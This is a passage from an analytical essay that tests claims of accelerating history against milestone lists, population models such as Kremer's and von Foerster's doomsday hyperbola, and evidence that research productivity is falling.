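Lists may have this spacing because history did accelerate in this way, or because people remember and record less about the distant past. A simple model shows how much of the spacing the second explanation could account for.

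Suppose that one important event has happened every year since life began, so that there has been no acceleration whatever. A historian in 2000 makes a list, and the chance that an event gets onto it is k/a, where a is the event's age in years and k is a constant. The expected number of entries between a younger age a₁ and an older age a₂ is

k·ln(a₂/a₁)

which depends only on the ratio of the two ages. With k = 1.44, the historian picks about one event from each doubling of age: one out of the two billion events between 4 and 2 billion years ago, and one out of the five between 10 and 5 years ago. The whole list has about 30 entries between 4 billion and 5 years ago. Modis has 26 in the same span.

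If the spacing were perfectly regular, the gap after an event of age a would be a/2, so Korotayev's method would give

y = 2/(2000 − t)

This differs from his formula for the real list only in having 2 instead of 2.054 and 2000 instead of 2029. A world in which nothing ever sped up would therefore produce almost the same hyperbola.

The model is unrealistic, because nobody thinks important inventions appeared at today's rate before there were people. But it shows that we cannot tell from this kind of fit whether history sped up or kept a steady pace while its older events were gradually forgotten.

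In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber listed notable events of the last 40,000 years and found that the intervals between them roughly halve each time and seem to converge within a few decades. He also asked whether this pattern was a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. A person might give the same amount of memory to the last year, the few years before that and the decades before those, and history books may divide their space in the same way for whole societies.

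The lists themselves show signs of this. One of Modis's milestones combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. In Sagan's list these are separate entries spread over about 240 million years. The transistor and the internet, 45 years apart, get a milestone each. A specialist in fossils could reasonably split the older entry into six, which would remove much of the acceleration in that part of the list.

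Sagan's list also shows how much the format affects the spacing of milestones. He fitted the history of the universe into a calendar of one year, in which a day stands for about 40 million years and a second for about 500 years. From 620 million to 82 million years ago, his entries come roughly every 40 million years, with no acceleration over half a billion years. From 4,800 years ago to the present, they come roughly every 500 years, again with no acceleration. Modis noticed this and complained that Sagan seemed to be filling in the calendar's slots.

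Modis's own grouping, however, has a similar effect. He sorted the 302 dates into time slots that get longer in proportion to age, chose the slots so that each held one cluster, and took one date from each. He defends this choice by saying that the clusters became obvious when he plotted the dates on several ordinary scales. But a list with one date per logarithmic slot is bound to be almost evenly spaced in logarithmic time, which is the pattern Korotayev later found in Modis's list.

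Lists that stop long ago also appear on the trend, even though they do not crowd events into recent centuries. The Encyclopaedia Britannica's list in Modis's collection, which covers the history of life, goes from the arrival of modern humans 100,000 years ago straight to "Present", so its final gap is 100,000 years. Another list goes from "Early Humans", two million years ago, straight to "Us". Whenever a list ends with the present, the last gap equals the age of the event before it, which puts the gap within a factor of two of the trend. A factor of two is hardly visible on a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, so such a list can leave out farming, writing and the steam engine and still seem to confirm the acceleration.

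### Independent lists and dates away from the present

Korotayev's main reply to such doubts is that Modis and Panov arrived at nearly the same curve without having heard of each other. Modis worked in Geneva from English-language sources, Panov worked in Moscow from mostly Russian ones, and they had no source in common. Their lists also differ a good deal. At least seven of Modis's milestones have no counterpart in Panov's list, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Korotayev says he had many complaints about the choice and dating of the milestones, and began to take the lists seriously only when both gave nearly the same formula.

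This removes the suspicion that one person picked events to suit a theory, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by both compilers, who were looking back from about the year 2000. The similarity of the formulas is also less surprising than it looks. Any list of events evenly spaced in logarithmic time gives an exponent close to 1. The spacing also determines the constant in the numerator, which equals α/(α − 1), where α is the factor by which the gaps shrink. The constant is 2 when the gaps halve and 1.5 when they shrink to a third, so two compilers who each spread twenty or thirty events over nine or ten orders of magnitude will get similar constants whichever events they choose.

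The high R² also doesn't show that the individual gaps follow the curve closely. By Korotayev's formula, each milestone in Modis's list should arrive after about half of the time remaining from the previous milestone to 2029. The actual shares range from 34% (between the first mammals and the first flowering plants) to 75% (between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*). R² is still near 1 because the times range from about 80 years to 10 billion, so an error by a factor of one and a half barely lowers it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) similarly criticizes Kurzweil for accepting an exponential fit to economic output because of its high R², when a logistic curve fitted better.

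Some lists record a slowdown, which counts against the idea that compilers see acceleration everywhere. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024) separates the early universe from the later record because development in the early universe decelerated for a few billion years. Physicists can use theory to date events in that period, so they depend less on what has survived or what seems memorable. Compilers of milestones in life and technology have no such theory to correct their choices.

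The other reply is that the lists date from around 2000, but the curves fitted to them put the singularity in 2027 or 2029. If the pattern came only from looking back, the curve should go to infinity in the year the list was made. This is a fair point against the simplest form of the objection, but very few milestones have any influence on the fitted date. Moving the singularity from 2000 to 2029 increases the time between it and a 1950 milestone by 58%, but the increase is less than 1% for the invention of writing and practically nothing for the dinosaurs.

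The next table gives the singularity date implied by each of the more recent milestones in Modis's list. The calculation assumes, in line with Korotayev's formula, that each gap is half of the time remaining until the singularity.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 3186 |
| Writing and the wheel | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2033 |
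| Greek democracy, the Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1557 |
| Zero and decimals, the fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 2362 |
| Printing, the scientific method | 539 | 314 | 2089 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 225 | 125 | 2025 |
| Modern physics, cars and aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 2000 |
| DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 2040 |

The implied dates range over more than 1,600 years. Only the last three milestones place the singularity in the early twenty-first century, and they rest largely on dates that Modis had to supply himself. Fixing the singularity at 2000 and refitting the rest of the formula lowers R² only from 0.9989 to about 0.9986, and fixing it at 2100 lowers it to about 0.9984. The list is therefore almost as compatible with a singularity in 2000, when Modis drew it up, or in 2100 as with one in 2029.

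The estimated date of the singularity also depends on the fitting method. Panov, who first presented his work in 2003, assumed that the gaps between the events on his list shrink by a constant factor, which he put at 2.67, and he got 2004. Korotayev got 2027 from the same events. He also reports that in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from a different series.

A better test would be an old calculation of the singularity's date. If acceleration really leads to a singularity in the 2020s, someone who calculated the date a century ago should also have arrived at the 2020s, but if the acceleration is only an effect of looking back, they should have arrived at a date near their own time. Korotayev mentions that the American historian Henry Adams calculated such a date from human history in 1909, using two methods. They gave 1921 and 2025, so critics and defenders can each cite one of his results.

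The same problem affects the reading that Modis prefers, a logistic curve that peaks around 1990, close to the last milestone on his list. Someone who lists fewer events the further back they look will always find the greatest rate of change close to their own time, whether they continue the curve upwards or downwards from there. Modis concluded that people alive today are at the "world's prime", and that the universe is about halfway through its life. Both conclusions require the peak to be a feature of the universe, but it may equally be a result of when he compiled his list.

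### The forecasts since 2002

Modis's two curves give different dates for future milestones, and some of those dates have passed. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* twenty years later, he wrote that the exponential curve had put new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. He now expected the next one around 2033, instead of 2038 as in the original paper. The date moved by five years because the update counts the gaps from the last milestone, in 1995, rather than from 2000. Counting from 2000 would put the three missing milestones in about 2013, 2020 and 2023, which have also passed.

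The exponential has failed more clearly in its predictions for recent years. In his 2012 chapter, Modis calculated that it predicted more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Nothing of the kind happened, so the gaps between milestones cannot have kept shrinking by a constant factor of 2.13 from 1995 onwards. This does not rule out Kurzweil's date of 2045, and a hyperbola with a later date also remains possible for now.

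The logistic forecast has not held up well either. In his update, Modis suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. If its date is 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the gap after 1995 was 27 years. The exponential forecast was 13 years and the logistic forecast was 38. If the date is instead 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the gap was 17 years, much closer to the exponential forecast. The result of the test therefore depends on which date is used, and the theory provides no basis for choosing one.

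Korotayev's formula also leaves room for judgment. Extended from 1995, it puts milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, with another due in 2026. Someone compiling a list could choose deep learning for the first and messenger-RNA vaccines for the second, but a stricter compiler would ask whether either is as important as the steam engine, and might accept no milestones at all. Korotayev would not count missing milestones as a failure, since he thinks the slowdown began decades ago.

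Modis's forecast of internet use is a reason for caution about his ceilings. The 2012 chapter repeats his forecast that use had reached its limit in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. About nine in ten people in both places now use the internet. Internet use did follow an S-curve, but he set the ceiling too low, which is easy to do while growth is still under way.

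His forecasts also change in the later papers. The 2002 curve, counted from 1995, put the second new milestone in 2078. The 2025 paper uses only 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, and puts the one after AI around 2050 to 2052. The peak has moved from around 1990 in the 2002 paper to "around our times" in the 2025 one. Modis (2026), with a list that again runs from fire to AI, finds that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing". A peak that comes from looking back from the present would move forward with time, as this one has, whereas a real peak in 1990 would have stayed there.

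## The case from population: more people, more ideas, faster growth

Unlike a list of milestones, world population can serve as evidence of acceleration without anyone having to judge which events were important. Population is only a stand-in for knowledge, but a fair one for most of history, when the harvest limited how many people could live.

Several economists explain the acceleration by population growth, without any new channel of heredity. Better techniques let the same land feed more people. More people have more ideas, and some of those ideas are better techniques. Each improvement therefore leads to more inventors, so the next one comes sooner.

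### How the loop produces a hyperbola

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a short model. Let K stand for the level of technology and P for the number of people. With a fixed amount of land, total output is

Y = K·P^α

where α is below 1 because each extra farmer on the same fields adds less than the one before. Kremer puts α at about 2/3. Output per person is then K/P^(1/3), which rises with technology and falls with crowding.

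Kremer next assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that people multiply when income per person is above some subsistence level s and die off when it is below. Population therefore settles where K/P^(1/3) = s, which gives

P = (K/s)³

If technology doubles, the population ends up eight times as large and people are no richer. The population's growth rate is three times that of technology.

The last assumption concerns ideas. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

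dK/dt = g·P·K

where g measures how inventive each person is. If P stayed the same, this would be the growth equation with φ = 1, or ordinary exponential growth. But P rises with K. Technology grows at the rate g·P, population grows at three times that rate, and so

dP/dt = 3g·P²

This is the hyperbolic case of the growth equation, φ = 2, with population in place of knowledge. Since P is proportional to K³, technology follows the same equation with φ = 4 and reaches infinity on the same date as population. The acceleration comes entirely from the growing number of inventors.

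The loop also works if old ideas are no help in finding new ones. In that case φ is 0, but the growth rate of population still rises as P^(2/3), which is enough to produce a hyperbola. Kremer rules out a φ above 1 because growth rates would then climb faster and faster even with a fixed population. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century to 2% at the end, but the twentieth century brought no further rise of that size. He estimates φ at 0.4 by combining the long-run population record with growth rates typical of the modern period. At that value, a fixed number of inventors would make a smaller percentage improvement each year.

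### Kremer's tests

The model implies that the growth rate of population is proportional to the number of people. If technology improved at a rate independent of population, the two would be unrelated. Kremer tested this against population estimates ranging from 125,000 toolmakers a million years ago to 5.3 billion people in 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. At the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, that coefficient gives growth of 1.6% a year and a singularity 63 years later, in 2023.

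The regression line fits early history less well than recent centuries. It accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates when every period counts equally, but only 62% when Kremer gives long periods more weight, which he thinks is the better method. In his table, population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 BC to 200 BC but by only 0.04% a year over the first thousand years AD, when there were far more people. The line implies about 0.05% for the earlier period and 0.11% for the later one. Kremer finds some sign of extra growth before 200 BC and suggests that people were still settling new land.

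His other test compares landmasses that were cut off from one another around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges. If their populations started with similar techniques and densities, the largest landmass had the most people and therefore the most inventors, so its technology should have advanced fastest.

Kremer's ranking of regions by their technology in 1500 matches their order by land area. The Old World comes first, followed by the Americas with their farming, cities and elaborate calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost some of their ancestors' techniques. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 24 for four regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

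Kremer also used the model to predict each region's population density. He set the pace of invention to match the Old World's density, so only the other three rows test the model.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
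| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is roughly right for Australia and Tasmania, where it predicts almost no change in 11,500 years, but its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. It also requires a pace of invention about six times what Kremer found in the world figures. One reason he offers is an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC.

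The ranking is better evidence than the densities, but it covers only four or five places, and they differ in more than size. Larger landmasses also tend to have more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

### The doomsday equation

Others noticed before Kremer that population grew faster as it got larger. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

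Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly leaves fewer surviving offspring as the bottle fills, and their numbers follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, in which case the population's growth rate would rise with its size. The argument resembles Kremer's but doesn't include land, income or inventions.

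The team found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarded any that seemed to copy one another, left the 1958 figure out of the calculation and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was

N = 1.79×10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth equation this corresponds to φ = 2.01. The typical error was about 7%.

The date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. According to *Freitag, der 13* (2026), an article on the Austrian news site Kosmo, von Foerster chose a day within that range that was both a Friday the 13th and his birthday.

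The next table compares the curve with later figures. Those up to 1980 come from Kremer's table.

| Year | Curve | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
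| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

The curve's fit over two thousand years depended on the population estimates available in 1960. Compared with Kremer's figures, the curve is 44% too low for the year 1 and 30% too low for 1000, and it comes within 10% only for the last few centuries before 1960. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev similarly calls the fit exceptional from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century.

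The curve forecast population well at first. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on a retrospective in the journal *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the curve beat conventional projections through the 1960s and 1970s because they kept underestimating growth. Actual population was above the curve. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still above at the halfway point in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that it fell below from about 1993. The two accounts hardly differ, since the formula puts the crossing at about 1994.

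The forecast had gone wrong much earlier than that. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until late 2026, or 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The real growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then fell. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Population was already above the curve, so the slowdown took thirty years to show in the total.

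The curve is a hyperbola, though some press accounts, including El Cronista's *Una predicción de un especialista de Harvard*, describe it as exponential. An exponential starting from the curve's 1960 values of 2.8 billion people and 1.5% annual growth would have reached 7.5 billion in November 2026, whereas the hyperbola passes 200 billion at the start of that year.

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. Researchers marked the day with a two-day meeting in Vienna, von Foerster's birthplace, organised by Victor Yakovenko of the University of Maryland. The invitation, Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, listed talks on the mathematics of singularities and on "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), a report from the meeting, describes much laughter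 and a serious debate about whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Speakers cited acid rain and the ozone layer, where alarming forecasts led governments to act.

Von Foerster's article did contain a warning of that kind. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, and calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant the rest. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern draws on von Foerster's papers to show that the authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death on the predicted day, then changed it to "be squeezed". Von Foerster had trained as a magician and stayed in character in public. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter about the article, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

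### Richer people had fewer children

The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster asked for this reduction, but no central mechanism brought it about. Instead, most people came to want smaller families. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they would like about two children.

The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, especially among children, and population grows quickly until birth rates follow. Ediev attributes most of the fast growth of recent centuries to this fall in mortality. Mortality could not keep falling at the same pace, because once nearly all children survive, there are few more deaths to prevent.

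Kremer uses his full model to explain why births fell when they did. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, so income per person never rises. Real populations need time to grow. While technology improved slowly, they could keep up, and nearly all of the gain went to supporting more people. As the loop sped up, technology began to improve faster than population could grow, and income per person rose. Above a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including more education and higher wages, which make time spent on children more costly, particularly for women. Population growth then slows while technology continues to improve.

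The loop therefore ends itself. It depends on extra output leading to more people, but output eventually grows fast enough to make people rich instead.

Even if everyone had wanted large families, the hyperbola would have failed before 2026. If a quarter of the population were women of childbearing age, each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, population would grow by 25% a year. The hyperbola required faster growth than that from the end of 2022.

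The failed date refutes the claim that population would follow the curve whatever else changed. Birchenall thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound and that the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a universal law. The failure does not refute the feedback loop itself, which predicts hyperbolic growth only while extra output goes toward supporting more people. Ediev thinks the curve may have fitted so well because a feedback of this kind existed.

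Kremer deserves less credit for explaining the slowdown than the acceleration, however, because he published thirty years after growth had peaked and already knew his model had to account for it.

More ideas no longer lead to more people, which is the important change for the singularity argument. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. The loop that Kremer described will not drive growth to infinity unless something other than people, such as machines, can produce the ideas.

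### One steady acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer's loop predicts gradual acceleration throughout history. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposed instead that the world economy has passed through separate eras, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Within each era φ is 1, and a new way of making a living raises the constant c.

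Hanson's argument resembles the one from channels of heredity, but its stages differ. His jumps in growth come with farming and industry, and neither writing nor print begins a new era. If he is right, growth will continue at its present rate until another era begins, and we have only two past jumps from which to guess when the next might come or how large it will be.

Nobody recorded economic output in early history, so it cannot settle the matter independently of population for that period. Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long noticed that population growth rose linearly with income per person between about 1850 and 1950, and he used that relation to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. The early part of Hanson's series therefore comes largely from the same population estimates that Kremer used.

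David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), returned to the idea of a single accelerating process but added chance to it. In his model, random shocks such as a plague or a boom push output above or below its expected path, and the effects persist. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve. When it is fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the growth rate rises roughly with the square root of output (a φ of about 1.5), and output becomes infinite at a median date of 2047. Output in recent decades has grown more slowly than the model predicts. Roodman does not believe in an infinite economy, and he takes the result to mean that the system is unstable and could collapse as well as take off.

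Adding chance to the model makes it easier to estimate how surprising an event like the Industrial Revolution would be if growth accelerated steadily, but it does not improve the early data. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), objected that estimates for the distant past are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few jumps. Much of the apparent support for hyperbolic growth comes from the last few centuries, and a single jump at the Industrial Revolution would explain the growth in that period just as well.

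The sources that Kremer reprints differ widely on early populations. For 4000 BC, his main source gives 7 million people and another, by Edward Deevey, 86.5 million. Deevey's figures imply that population grew by 0.07% a year from 8000 BC to 4000 BC, but by only 0.01% a year over the next four thousand years, although it was by then sixteen times larger. In a third source, population is almost constant at about 300 million from the year 1 to 1000. Kremer finds a strong relation between population and growth in all of these sources, but the modern figures, which are largely the same in each, would produce one whatever happened earlier.

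Kremer replies that the people who compiled his main source thought population jumps after a major invention and then levels off, so any bias in their guesses should count against his theory. He also points to averages over very long periods, in which errors matter less. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. These averages show that growth sped up before the Industrial Revolution. But the largest increase, by a factor of about fifty, came with farming, which fits Hanson's eras too. The later doubling favours Kremer, if the estimates are accurate enough to show such a small difference.

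In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refits population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. Growth was exponential at first, with a doubling time of about 1,440 years, then gradually became faster than exponential. It turned hyperbolic only around 1700, following a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to hyperbolic growth to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. On this reading, von Foerster's hyperbola describes about three centuries of growth, not two thousand years. Yakovenko expects population to peak around 2030, half a century earlier than the United Nations projects, so the next decade or two should show which forecast is closer.

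How long population growth stayed hyperbolic affects what anyone could have forecast from it. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used their equation and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Such stable predictions would support a real singularity, but the dates calculated from Kremer's table are less stable. Someone in 200 BC who assumed φ = 2 and knew the growth rate of the previous three centuries would have predicted an infinite population around AD 540. The same method in AD 800, after two centuries of slow growth, gives a date around 2900.

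## The case that knowledge becomes harder to gain

Kremer's simple model assumes that each person improves technology by the same small percentage, however advanced the technology already is. Sceptics of the singularity think this is too optimistic. They accept that old discoveries help people make new ones, but argue that the next discovery usually takes more work than the last. On this view, the rapid progress of the past two centuries required an enormous increase in research, and progress will slow unless the increase continues.

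### Modis and the S-curve

In his 2012 chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, Modis argues that natural growth is logistic, whether it is rabbits filling a fenced field or a rumour spreading. He concludes that anything that seems to grow exponentially is on the early part of an S-curve.

Modis also estimates how much growth is left by the time people notice it. A logistic curve falls visibly behind the matching exponential when it reaches about 13% of its ceiling, and Modis thinks that a process below roughly a tenth of its ceiling rarely has much effect on society. From these figures and a few historical cases, he concludes that something whose growth has begun to look explosive can grow by a further factor of 14 at most. For example, an exponential fits cumulative oil production in the United States up to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, but by then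 the country had already produced about a fifth of the total at which his S-curve levels off.

The rule works less well for computer chips. In 2012, Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about thirty times as many, although the M3 Max includes a graphics processor, which slightly inflates the comparison. Modis's population curves also show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling. His curve for the twentieth century is already flattening, while his curve for the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, give or take 75%.

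Modis is surely right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever, but, as Sandberg noted, a limit is less obvious for knowledge than for fuel. The sceptics need a reason, based on how discovery works, to think that progress slows long before it reaches a physical limit.

### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher offered such a reason in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He distinguished information, which fills journals, from knowledge, which is information that people have organised and understood. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he measures the significance of new information by how much it adds in proportion to what people already have. If I is the stock of information, a small addition dI then increases knowledge by

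dK = a·dI/I

where a is a constant. Adding up these increases gives K = a·log I, so knowledge grows by equal steps when information multiplies by equal factors. If a thousand papers contain three units of knowledge, ten thousand contain four and a hundred thousand contain five. Rescher, in *Epistemetrics*, calls this "Gibbon's Law of Logarithmic Returns", after the historian Edward Gibbon.

If returns are logarithmic, exponential growth in resources produces linear progress. Resources for science that grow by 5% a year increase tenfold every 46 years, and each tenfold increase advances science by the same amount. According to Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher originally inferred logarithmic returns after seeing that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a roughly steady rate while their resources grew exponentially.

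Cotton-Barratt reached the same law by considering how much work problems take to solve. Suppose one problem in a field takes a year of work, another takes ten years and a third takes a hundred. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved one after a year of work, two after 11 and three after 111. The law follows whenever the work required varies over many orders of magnitude and the benefits vary much less. He thinks it fits new drug approvals in the United States, which have continued at a fairly steady pace despite exponentially growing budgets, although other causes may contribute.

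Cotton-Barratt argues that Rescher's law should fail at both ends of a field's life, with higher returns at the start and lower ones at the end. Roland Wagner-Döbler (2001) found something like this in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, which compares the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number who made first-rate contributions. A logarithm fitted both subjects except in their early phases, when a square root fitted better. This matters for the singularity argument because, with square-root returns, effort that grows by 4% a year produces output that grows by 2% a year, which is still exponential. A science that kept founding new fields might therefore avoid Rescher's law for a long time.

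The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his essay *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that progress is linear. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and in the twentieth century it seems to have grown about tenfold every 50 years. Yet Chollet thought physics had advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He thought the growing number of patents measured how many people a field employs rather than its progress. He had no data on progress itself at the time, but later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen. They asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in pairs and found little sign that later ones were more important.

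To explain why more scientists did not mean faster progress, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. He gave each one a random impact between 0 and 100 and a random effort requirement in the same range. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the remaining discoveries that gave the greatest total impact within that limit. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder, and that this cancels out the exponential growth in the number of researchers.

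His figures don't support that conclusion. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, but here the fraction is 39% for the second and 79% for the third. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are within 3% of what they would be if total impact grew with the square root of the number of researchers. The same relation follows from the random distributions he chose, and it holds until researchers have done about a third of the work in the field. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, total progress would also grow exponentially, at half the rate, until the field was nearly exhausted.

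Chollet would have gotten logarithmic returns only if discoveries had varied much more widely in value per unit of effort. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that models of this kind largely assume their conclusion. If a model assumes that a few lines of inquiry are vastly more promising than the rest, and that people pursue those first, it will produce steeply diminishing returns. Whether real discoveries are distributed this way is an empirical question.

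In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the growth of knowledge from citations among 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They treat each paper as a belief and each citation as a sign that one belief builds on another. Their index of knowledge is the difference between two entropies, or measures of uncertainty, one that ignores the connections between papers and one that includes them. The index therefore measures how much uncertainty those connections remove. The number of papers grew exponentially, but the index grew in nearly a straight line, both for science as a whole and within separate disciplines.

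I think this result is much weaker than it looks. The index can't exceed the entropy of the collection, which for N papers is at most the logarithm of N. The number of papers grew exponentially, so its logarithm grew only linearly, and the index could not have kept growing exponentially whatever the papers contained. The result does show that the index kept rising, which wasn't guaranteed.

Kang and colleagues add a test that doesn't depend on the index. Among 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, they found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof. There were many more mathematicians by the end of this period, so the result fits the sceptics' view. But the sample is small and leaves out conjectures that are still unproved.

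Kang and colleagues also found that in many fields the index follows one straight line for a while and then bends onto another. These bends tend to come when the field has produced unusually disruptive papers. They suggest that people mistook these bursts for exponential growth.

### Adding research effort to the growth equation

The growth equation dK/dt = c·K^φ has no place for the number of people doing research. Economists put it in by replacing the constant c:

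dK/dt = θ·S^λ·K^φ

S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and less than 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The returns parameter φ still measures how strongly existing knowledge affects the gain, but now for a given amount of effort.

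To find the long-run growth rate g, divide both sides by K:

g = θ·S^λ / K^(1 − φ)

If effort grows at a rate n, the top of the fraction grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. For g to stay constant, the two must match, so

g = λn/(1 − φ)

as long as φ is below 1. With λ = 1, φ = −2 and effort growing by 3% a year, knowledge grows by 1% a year. The value φ = −2 means that when knowledge doubles, the yearly gain from each researcher falls to a quarter.

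If effort stops growing, n is zero and so is the long-run growth rate of knowledge. Knowledge still increases, but by a smaller percentage each year. Starting from growth of 1% a year, the rate falls to 0.25% after a century, and the stock of knowledge is then 1.59 times its starting size. If effort had kept growing by 3% a year, the stock would have been 2.72 times its starting size.

### Falling research productivity

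If φ is below 1, steady percentage growth requires more and more researchers. The best-known test is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They report that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity falls sharply. They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. This ratio would stay constant if φ were 1.

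Bloom, Jones and colleagues count researchers indirectly, by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. Their case studies start with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows steadily by about 35% a year. In their 2017 working paper, which gives the full calculations, research effort by more than thirty semiconductor firms and equipment makers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the same rate of doubling took 18 times as many researchers. The figure depends on which spending counts as semiconductor research, but research productivity still falls 8-fold on the narrowest definition that includes the whole industry, and 26-fold on the broadest.

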